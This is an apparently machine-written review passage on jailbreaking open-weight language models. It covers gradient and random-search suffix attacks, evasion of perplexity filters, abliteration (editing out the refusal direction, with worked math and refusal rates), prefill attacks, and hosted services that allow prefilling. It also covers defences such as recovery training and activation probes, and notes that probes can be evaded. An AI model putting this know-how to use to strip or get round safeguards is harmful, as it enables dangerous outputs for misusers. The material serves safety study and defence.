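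Success on small models doesn't guarantee success on larger ones. For *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Tan, Li and colleagues ran the original method on three open-weight models and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The method succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, 39.9% on a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% on OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has 20 billion. On harmful programming requests, the rate for gpt-oss was 12.3%.

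Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but the three models also come from different companies, which trained them differently. The researchers allowed only about 20,000 tests per attack, less than a tenth of the original number, so an attacker who ran more tests would probably do better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) isolates the effect of size better because it compares models of different sizes from one family, Pythia. In four of six tasks, including spotting spam, extra computing power helped the attacker less against larger models. In the other two, size made almost no difference.

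### How much do the gradients matter?

Having a model's weights gives an attacker several advantages, including gradients, exact probabilities and unlimited private tries, so researchers can measure what gradients contribute only by removing them and keeping the rest. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) did this with Llama 2 7B. Its program makes random replacements and keeps the one with the lowest loss, so it uses the model's probabilities but not its gradients. With the same amount of computing and the same length of added text, it succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points), compared with 45% (±5 points) for GCG, which uses gradients.

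Gradients made little or no measurable difference in this test. That fits the evidence that they rank replacements poorly. If many replacements help a little, random choices will find some of them too.

Nurlanov and colleagues gained far more by addressing a flaw in the loss itself. L covers only the target opening, and a model may begin with those agreeable words and then refuse, so the text with the lowest loss is not always the best jailbreak. They kept a record of texts from throughout the search, tried a varied selection on the model and used a judge to see which worked. Together with a stricter version of the loss, this raised the success rate from 42% to 80%. Some of the gain comes from more tries, because the program checks many candidates before choosing one.

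A search without gradients can still depend heavily on access to the weights. This search used about 250,000 tests per request and needed the probability of the target after each one. On a private computer, that only takes time. On a hosted service, the attacker would have to pay for all those suspicious prompts without getting banned, and the service would have to reveal the probabilities the search needs. Xu and colleagues likewise note in their survey that such feedback makes a search efficient, but that the process takes a lot of computing and many queries.

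A well-written prompt can also make up for a lack of gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes an attack that starts with a hand-written prompt and uses random search to find text to add to it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compares this attack with others on ten open-weight models. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for a method in which a language model rewrites the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 95% of requests and GCG on 9%.

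This comparison can't show how much gradients help on their own, because GCG had no hand-written prompt to start from. It does suggest that a good prompt helps an attacker more than gradients do. But a hand-written prompt isn't essential either, since Nurlanov and colleagues' best result on Llama 2 was 90.2% without one.

The measured success rates of these attacks also depend on the test conditions. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same hand-written prompt and random search had a success rate of only 2% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 82% in Boreiko and colleagues' test of that model. Adding an ordinary system prompt that described a personality raised the rate from 2% to 58%, with no change to the attack. With a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B, one such system prompt lowered the rate from 54% to 2%. Someone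 who runs a model at home writes the system prompt, so they can try several.

### Do people do better than gradients?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, compares attack methods on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences add protective instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter the input or use a hidden test to detect tampering. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or with little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

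The researchers had four ways of finding attacks:

- Gradient search, using GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts, sees the results and learns from its scores.
- Automated search, in which a language model repeatedly varies the most promising prompts so far. The paper's summary calls this random search, although the changes are not purely random.
- A contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people took part.

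The researchers chose the methods they expected to work best on each defence, so they did not test every method against every defence. They tried gradient search on only one defence, a protective prompt that its inventors had written with the help of gradients. Against that prompt, gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, a difference too small to establish that either is better.

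The contest was a different kind of test, in which participants attacked AI assistants through prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in a calendar entry so that the assistant would send an unwanted email. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and one person's success counted for the whole group. The search had one run of up to 800 queries, and several runs would probably have done better. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

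The study can't show whether people outperform gradient attacks, because it never compared the two directly and its contest was about prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues are nonetheless firm in their view that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. The research on hand-written prompts also suggests that people do better, but it mixes human and automated work.

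Knowing how a defence works may help an attacker more than gradients do. One of the 12 defences runs the assistant twice, the second time with a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same action in both runs. The automated search got past this defence 76% of the time without a description of how it worked. When the researchers gave the search a full description, it found instructions that applied only during the real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

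### Odd-looking text and filters

Gradient search chooses tokens for their effect on the loss, regardless of meaning, so the added text tends to look like gibberish. Zou and colleagues found some readable fragments in their added text, including a rough instruction to the model to begin by agreeing, but no ordinary user would have written the whole string. A hosted service can look for such attacks by checking how unusual each prompt is before the model receives it.

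The standard measure is perplexity. If P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₙ are the probabilities of each successive token given what came before, then

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/Pₙ)^(1/n).

For example, three tokens with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 have a perplexity of 10, the cube root of 10 × 20 × 5. If the probabilities are 1 in 50,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the perplexity is 100,000. A filter can block any text with a perplexity above a chosen limit, but a low limit would also block computer code and other unusual but innocent text.

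Boreiko and colleagues built a filter of this kind by counting how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. They set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The filter stopped nearly all the ready-made texts from GCG and from the random search with a hand-written prompt.

Boreiko and colleagues then changed both attacks to consider only replacements that would pass the filter. Average success fell only from 28% to 24% for GCG, and from 89% to 82% for random search. The filter is good at stopping people who copy an old string, but much worse at stopping someone who prepares for it. But the tests assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked. A hosted service can keep that secret, and an attacker who must work it out by trial and error may attract attention.

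Someone who runs an open-weight model at home faces no such filter, so a string of gibberish works as well as a fluent paragraph, and the user doesn't need to use any computing power to make the string look natural.

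## What do a model's internal activations show about refusal?

Gradient search changes the text a model receives. Someone with the weights can also read and change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes from that text.

For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer of the model in turn adds its results to the list, and after the last layer the model uses the list to calculate the probability of every possible next token. Individual numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, but patterns across many of them often do. In sentences about the past, for instance, some numbers might be slightly higher than usual and others slightly lower, in roughly the same proportions each time. Just as two numbers mark a point on a map, the 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Strengthening a pattern moves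 that point along a straight line, so researchers call the pattern a direction.

### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern of this kind in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model a set of harmful requests, which it usually refused, and a set of harmless ones, which it usually answered. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

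direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

Any two requests differ in many ways, such as length and wording. Across a whole set, most of these differences cancel out, and the subtraction leaves what the harmful requests have in common. The model refuses these requests, but they are also about unpleasant subjects, so the subtraction alone can't show that the pattern has anything to do with refusing.

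The researchers therefore changed the activations while the models ran. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. The second test is important because a model that stops refusing might just be broken, but a broken model would be unlikely to start refusing harmless requests, such as one for a recipe. Arditi and colleagues named this direction in the activations after its effect on refusals, but left open what it represents, which could also be something like danger.

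### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers. They average (3, 1) for requests the model refuses and (1, 1) for requests it answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0). Only the proportions matter, so researchers scale this difference to length one, which gives the direction (1, 0).

A new harmful request produces the activations (2.8, 0.9). To measure how much of the direction they contain, multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 2.8 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.8. Subtracting 2.8 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.9). In general, for activations x and a direction r of length one,

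x′ = x − (x · r) r,

where x · r is the amount just calculated. The second number, which stands for everything else the model has worked out about the request, stays the same. Adding works the other way round. If a harmless request produces (1.1, 1.2), adding (2, 0) turns it into (3.1, 1.2), which looks like a request that the model refuses.

In a real model, the direction is spread over thousands of numbers that also serve other purposes, rather than having its own number as in the toy example, so removing it can disturb other abilities. The toy example also shows only averages, while the activations for individual requests vary and the two groups can overlap. Finally, the toy example has a single layer, whereas later layers in a real model transform the output of earlier ones, so changing one layer has effects that simple subtraction can't predict.

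In the toy example, removal sets the first number to 0, but the average for answered requests was 1. A harmless request at (1, 1) moves to (0, 1), so the change affects every request, including those the model would have answered anyway.

### What "abliterated" means

Removing the direction from the activations requires a program that intervenes every time the model runs. Editing the weights makes the same change permanent. Each layer uses a table of weights to add its results to the running list, and someone can edit these tables so that no layer adds anything along the direction. In the toy example, a layer that would have added (0.5, 0.2) now adds (0, 0.2).

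*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) defines abliteration as an edit to a model's weights so that they can no longer produce the refusal direction. The edit needs only a small set of contrasting requests, with no retraining and no examples of harmful answers. The edited, or "abliterated", model runs like any other, so people can share it as an ordinary file.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, measured the effect on three models, using 550 harmful questions and a language model as judge. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects.

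| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9% | 59.6% |

Most of the refusals disappeared, and the exam scores fell by less than two points.

### Why refusal can go while knowledge stays

A model's refusals seem to be largely separate from what it knows. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested this on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Removing the refusal direction made the model less likely to refuse questions that called for a written answer. When the same material was in multiple-choice form, the probability of the correct letter hardly changed, so the edit did not add to what the model already knew.

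A model's refusal direction and its patterns for moral content can form at different stages of training. The research institute Ai2 publishes snapshots of its OLMo-3 model from throughout its training, so outsiders can see when a pattern appears. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) calculated one refusal direction for the pretrained model and another for the finished one. The two were only weakly similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.155, about twice the upper range for comparable random directions. The patterns the model used for moral content, however, had formed during pretraining, and later training only shifted them. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, but the model's moral judgement score was 0.75, compared with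 0.73 before.

He concludes that safety training built OLMo-3's refusals almost from scratch, as a thin layer of control over a model that already understood the subject. Kissane and colleagues had earlier found evidence of more continuity between pretrained and finished models. Pretrained models already refused some requests, and refusal directions from finished models also worked on the pretrained ones. On both accounts, a model gains most of its knowledge before refusal training, and that knowledge doesn't depend on the training.

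Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction had little effect on most standard tests but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured drops of 3.0 to 8.3 points on this test in seven models. When they searched for a direction that would disturb harmless answers as little as possible, the average drop was about 40% smaller, so part of the original drop came from an imprecise direction.

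Refusal training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and adds a refusal behavior that someone can remove by editing the model. A hosted model may well have the same weakness, but exploiting it this way requires white-box access. The edit also takes far less computation than gradient search. A single edit applies to every later request, and the person typing the requests doesn't need to know anything about activations.

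### Several directions instead of one

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea that refusal depends on one direction. They used gradients, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that met three requirements. Removing a direction had to make the model answer harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse, and removing it had to leave the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

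They found families of such directions, which they call concept cones. Suppose removing (1, 0, 0) stops a model from refusing, and so does removing (0, 1, 0). If the two directions are in a cone, removing any mixture of positive amounts of them, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), also stops the model from refusing. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Cones with more dimensions were less reliable, especially in small models, because more of their directions had little effect.

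Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, so that the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. If a later layer copies the first number into the second, removing the first also removes what the layer would have copied. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real refusal directions, so they set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged in every layer.

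Several directions passed, though each additional one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once produced more harmful answers, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in different ways. Removing several average-based directions together did not have this effect.

A search through thousands of dimensions might find directions that break refusal but normally play no part in it. To check, the researchers used GCG to look for text that weakened one of the independent directions when added to the prompt. The text they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. This shows that text in the prompt can affect the direction. It is weaker evidence that the direction caused the jailbreaks, because the search also rewarded text that made the model begin by agreeing.

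The researchers also acknowledge that training all the directions to reproduce the same sample answers and refusals may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. They had produced those samples with the original average-based direction.

### Different reasons for refusing

A model may decline to help with a burglary, describe its childhood, or summarise a document that the user forgot to attach. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

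Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. How the model refused depended on the direction. The direction from personal questions made it stress that it wasn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

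When the safety direction was removed, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. On a pool of test prompts shared by all the directions, removing the safety direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal turned 70% to 87% of them into answers. Removing a single direction can therefore eliminate most refusals, but the effect depends on which refusals were used to calculate it.

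Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations down into simpler components, to explain the overlap. A small set of components appeared in all 11 kinds of refusal, alongside others specific to a subject or style, such as legal disclaimers. Different directions would then be different mixtures of the same components, and adding any of these directions would strengthen the components shared by all kinds of refusal.

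### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction usually produced a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request. They also found cases in which a model refused a request that its activations marked as harmless.

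A model's activations may still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal, according to the summary of this research in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages. *HARC* (2026) found in five model families that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are close in some layers and far apart in others. It offers the hypothesis that some jailbreaks exploit this gap.

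Model families may differ in what prompts a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's refusals responded to a narrow signal of harm and not to most of the moral content the model used to judge right and wrong, while Llama's refusals drew on moral content more broadly. He ran the full causal test only on OLMo-3, with 42 pairs of requests, so the comparison is tentative.

### Training refusal to spread out

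Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that refusal depends on a single direction because models usually learn short, formulaic refusals. If so, different training should change that. They trained their three models on 4,289 longer refusals, each of which introduced the topic, declined, and gave an ethical reason. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful.

After abliteration, the retrained models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful questions. The edit also damaged them more than it had damaged the ordinary models. Llama 2's exam score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about 11% of its answers were incoherent, while the ordinary version remained fully coherent after the same edit. Refusal had apparently become harder to separate from the model's other abilities. The judge may have counted some garbled answers as safe, which would inflate the refusal rate, but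 there were too few to explain the whole difference in refusal rates.

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched off the parts of a model that reacted most differently to harmful and harmless requests, trained the rest to refuse, and then switched those parts back on. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (specific and convincing). With the refusal direction removed, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.80 before this training and 0.08 after it. Llama 3.2 3B's score fell less, from 0.57 to 0.30.

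Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, targeted the direction itself. They measured how well it separates harmful from harmless requests with the ratio

separation = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances),

where the averages and variances are those of the amount of the direction in each request's activations. In the toy, the averages are 3 and 1. If each variance is 0.25, the separation is 2² / 0.5 = 8. If training moved the first average to 1.2, the separation would fall to 0.2² / 0.5 = 0.08, and subtracting the averages would reveal very little.

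Brugere and colleagues trained models to reduce this ratio while still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, removing the average-based direction gave a harm score of 0.80 for the original model and 0.05 for the retrained one, so the retrained model must have been refusing by some other means. The researchers did not test more powerful methods of finding a new direction in the retrained model, so the result does not show that its refusal is impossible to remove.

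### What remains of the single-direction claim

Arditi and colleagues found that, in many open-weight models, subtracting one average of the model's activations from another gives a direction whose removal suppresses most refusals of harmful requests and leaves most abilities in place. The later studies repeatedly reproduced this result before complicating it. Brugere and colleagues call it contested whether refusal is one-dimensional, but that dispute doesn't undermine the practical finding.

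Refusal involves more than this one direction, even though removing it can stop a model from refusing. Other directions also control refusal, different kinds of refusal have different directions, and recognising harm is partly separate from declining to help. Ordinary safety training also seems to be what concentrates refusal in one place, since other training can reduce that concentration.

All of these findings come from fairly small models. Wollschläger, Joad, Brugere and their colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion weights. The largest model in the original study had 72 billion, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1.

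### Detecting harmful requests from activations

Defenders can use the same measurements in a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the conversation is harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy example, a probe could flag any request whose first number is above 2, so it would flag (2.8, 0.9) but not (1, 1).

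Probes take little extra computation because the model calculates its activations anyway, whereas a filter like DeepSeek's needs a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's hosted models, cites research in which probes often detected problems earlier and more efficiently than programs that read the text.

A probe can also score an answer as the model writes it. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) produce a score at every token and average the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't get an answer flagged. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.5 even though the third score is above it.

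A probe that relied on the refusal direction would be useless on an abliterated model. In the toy example, the first number would always be 0, so no request would exceed the threshold. The harmfulness direction is a more promising signal. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content, across several jailbreak methods. They report that the signal also withstood attempts to retrain the model.

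Good results on broad tests may not carry over to harder cases. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a detector on the 4,096 activations of Llama 3.1 8B, but it left the jailbreaks out of one of its main datasets and used only the plainly worded requests. It is also much easier to tell an obvious crime from a cooking question than to tell a criminal from a researcher who studies the same crime.

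*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested that harder distinction with 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic. With a threshold set on broader data, the probe for a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Moving the threshold may not solve the problem. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 0.6 and 0.5 in one pair, and 0.9 and 0.8 in another, the probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to block the harmful request at 0.6 also blocks the harmless one at 0.8.

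A probe, like a filter, protects a copy of a model only if the operator chooses to run the probe. Brugere and colleagues also cite research showing that activations can be reshaped to get past probes without changing the model's behaviour.

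## Why does control over the start of an answer weaken refusals?

Prefilling takes almost no technical work, unlike editing a model's activations or weights. The attacker writes the first words of the answer and lets the unmodified model continue from there.

Control over the start of an answer weakens refusals because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on both the request and the answer so far. The program that runs the model gives it a single text containing the request, a marker for where the answer starts, and any words already in the answer. Anyone who controls the program can add words after the marker, and nothing in the text shows who wrote them.

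Suppose a reader asks the publisher's model from the first section who committed the murder in a detective novel. Normally, the program picks the first token of the answer using the probabilities

p(next token | request),

and refusal training has made the start of a refusal by far the most likely choice. The reader could instead write an opening in which the model agrees to reveal the murderer, and break off just before the name. The program then picks the next token using

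p(next token | request, fixed opening).

A refusal would be an odd way to finish that sentence, while a name fits perfectly. Without the reader's help, the chance of getting this answer is

p(answer | request) = p(opening | request) × p(rest of answer | request, opening).

Refusal training might cut the chance that a model starts a harmful answer to 0.1% but leave a 90% chance that it finishes the answer once started. The model would then give the full answer in about one run in 1,100. If the user writes the start of the answer, the chance rises to 90%.

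GCG, the gradient search described earlier, also targets the first factor, but it takes many thousands of runs of the model. Someone who can prefill the answer only has to type the opening.

### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that developers' training mostly changes that first factor. They call this "shallow" safety alignment. They tested Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both models refused in stock phrases. Llama began 96.1% of its answers with one of two phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase.

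The researchers first tried prefilling in reverse. They used a refusal to start the answers of both models' pretrained versions, which had no refusal training. Depending on the refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The models had already learned in pretraining that a refusal is usually followed by more refusal. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

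To see whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its pretrained version, token by token, along the text of harmful answers. At each position they calculated the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q),

where p is a token's probability in the chat model and q its probability in the pretrained one. For example, imagine that the next token can only continue a refusal or continue an answer. If training has raised the probability of refusal from 10% to 95%, D is about 2. If it has raised it from 10% to 12%, D is about 0.002. In both real models, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same words as the model without refusal training.

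Further training showed the same pattern. Training Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples changed its predictions for the first few tokens most and raised its rate of harmful answers to 88.9%. When the researchers repeated the training but strongly limited changes to the first five tokens, and weakly limited changes to later ones, the rate was 4.6%.

Qi and colleagues offer two reasons why training takes the shortcut. First, people who write example refusals don't normally start with half a harmful answer and then change course. Second, when developers reward or penalise answers the model has written, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so there is little harmful text later in its answers to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof that, under its assumptions, common training methods concentrate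 their changes on the early tokens and leave later predictions close to the pretrained model's.

A model can register that a request is harmful and still continue a harmful answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that prefilled models' activations marked requests as harmful just as strongly as when the models refused. Strengthening that signal during the first half of the answer brought back some refusals, but strengthening it during the second half had almost no effect. The choice between refusing and answering therefore seems to stay open past the first token, but not for the whole answer.

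### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues propose training on the missing cases. They assembled 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama 2 to refuse straight away. The other half, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal, even in mid-sentence. They also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would stay useful.

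The table shows how often prefilling then produced a harmful answer.

| Length of fixed opening | Original Llama 2 7B | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Other attacks also became less effective. GCG's success rate on its original test set fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. An attack that only varies how randomly the program picks tokens fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on its own test set. That attack relies on the model occasionally missing its usual refusal phrase, so a model that can refuse later should resist it.

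The prefilling test was fairly easy for the retrained model because the openings were the beginnings of harmful answers, like those in its training, and were well within the 100 tokens that the training covered. An attacker could try longer or more unusual openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports that training a model to suppress unsafe text deeper into the answer makes it more resistant to prefilling.

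### A test of 50 models

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls shallow safety training a known feature of current models, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, whose evidence comes from two small models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), from the non-profit institute FAR.AI, tested prefilling much more widely in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 strategies on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main test set had 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

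For each request, the researchers prepared five openings for each of 23 strategies, 115 in all. An abliterated model wrote most of the openings, since an ordinary model might have refused. None of the strategies was tailored to a particular model.

Two other models judged the answers. One scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how much practical help it gave, and the other labelled it harmful or not. In the main results, an answer counted as a success only if the first judge scored it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. Neither judge received the fixed opening, so an agreeable start couldn't count as a success by itself.

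With 115 tries, even a rare lapse would probably show up, so the researchers also sent every request 115 times without an opening. They reported two success rates, with and without prefilling:

- For the best single strategy, a request counted if any of that strategy's five openings worked. The comparison without prefilling divided the 115 plain tries into 23 groups of five and used the best group.
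- For all strategies together, a request counted if any of the 115 tries worked.

The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It succeeded on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though the researchers had to make gpt-oss skip its reasoning. With all strategies available, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%.

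How much prefilling adds to an attack's success depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests within 115 tries without prefilling, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Prefilling made a much bigger difference to Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models, which were among the best at refusing requests without it.

Success rates varied widely between strategies. Across six large models, an opening that expressed general willingness succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, compared with 47.1% for one that mentioned the specific request. This gap fits the explanation in terms of probabilities, because a vague opening leaves many natural ways to continue, including a refusal. The best strategy averaged 73.7%, and openings that scrambled the text mostly failed.

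Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were easier to attack. But the researchers compared sizes using the attack success rate for all strategies together, which was close to 100% for most models, so a modest benefit from size would be hard to see.

Struppek and colleagues relied on automated judges and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They read some of the answers and found that the judges had got a few wrong, but not enough to change the overall pattern. Most of the requests were general questions, so the results may differ for specialised technical problems.

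### Why some reasoning models resisted

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer. In the main test, the researchers put the fixed opening at the start of this reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote the harmful material in the reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because whoever runs the model can read its reasoning.

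Against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, however, all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests when the opening was placed in the model's reasoning. The model usually went on to explain briefly why the request was not allowed, and then refused. Qi and colleagues wanted their training to produce this kind of recovery from a bad start. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning and fixed the start of the final answer instead, the success rate rose to at least 99%.

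Qwen3-Next Thinking also seems to recover by reasoning. An opening tailored to that model succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 points more than the best general strategy. Cutting the reasoning short after the opening raised the success rate to 83.8%. Reasoning alone doesn't protect a model, though, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 also reason but are still vulnerable. Protection probably depends on whether training has taught the model to check the request again while it reasons.

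### The cost in answer quality

An attacker who makes a model skip its reasoning may get worse answers. Struppek and colleagues measured this with harmless problems. On a mathematics test, gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2%, but most strategies for skipping its reasoning lowered the score by 10 to 54 points. On a set of difficult science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points. They point out that many harmful requests call for facts rather than long reasoning, so the loss may matter less to an attacker.

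A tailored opening that kept the reasoning in place avoided most of the damage. With it, gpt-oss lost 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science, and the opening still succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests. The Qwen3-Next models, which also kept their reasoning, lost little or nothing in mathematics under most strategies.

The researchers also compared prefilled models with abliterated versions of the same models, which answer without a fixed opening. GPT-5.2 judged which answers were clearer, deeper and more complete. It chose the prefilled model's answer in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the abliterated model's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and GPT-5.2 did not check whether the answers were true.

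### Hosted services that allow prefilling

Prefilling requires control over how a model runs, but not access to its weights. Some hosted services let customers write the start of an answer because this has ordinary uses. For example, DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to make a model reply with only code.

Several services still offered prefilling in late 2026. Mistral, a French developer, documents it as a way to enforce a format, and Moonshot, which runs Kimi, also suggests it for keeping a model in character. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists it for the V4 models, and the company's *Chat Completions API* shows that customers can fix the start of the reasoning too. Alibaba Cloud documented a similar option for its Qwen models in early 2026. These companies can still filter the answers and ban customers.

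Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for tasks such as skipping introductions. Anthropic has removed the option from its newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That model's *System Card* (2026) calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models older than the 4.6 generation still accept it, but most of its legitimate uses, such as getting past unnecessary refusals, no longer need it because newer models follow instructions better.

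Removing the option to write the start of an answer doesn't stop customers from inventing earlier parts of a conversation. A customer can send Claude Opus 4.6 a false history in which it has already helped with something harmful, then ask it to continue. Anthropic found the model still vulnerable to this, though less so than other models.

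## Why do people now share altered models as well as prompts?

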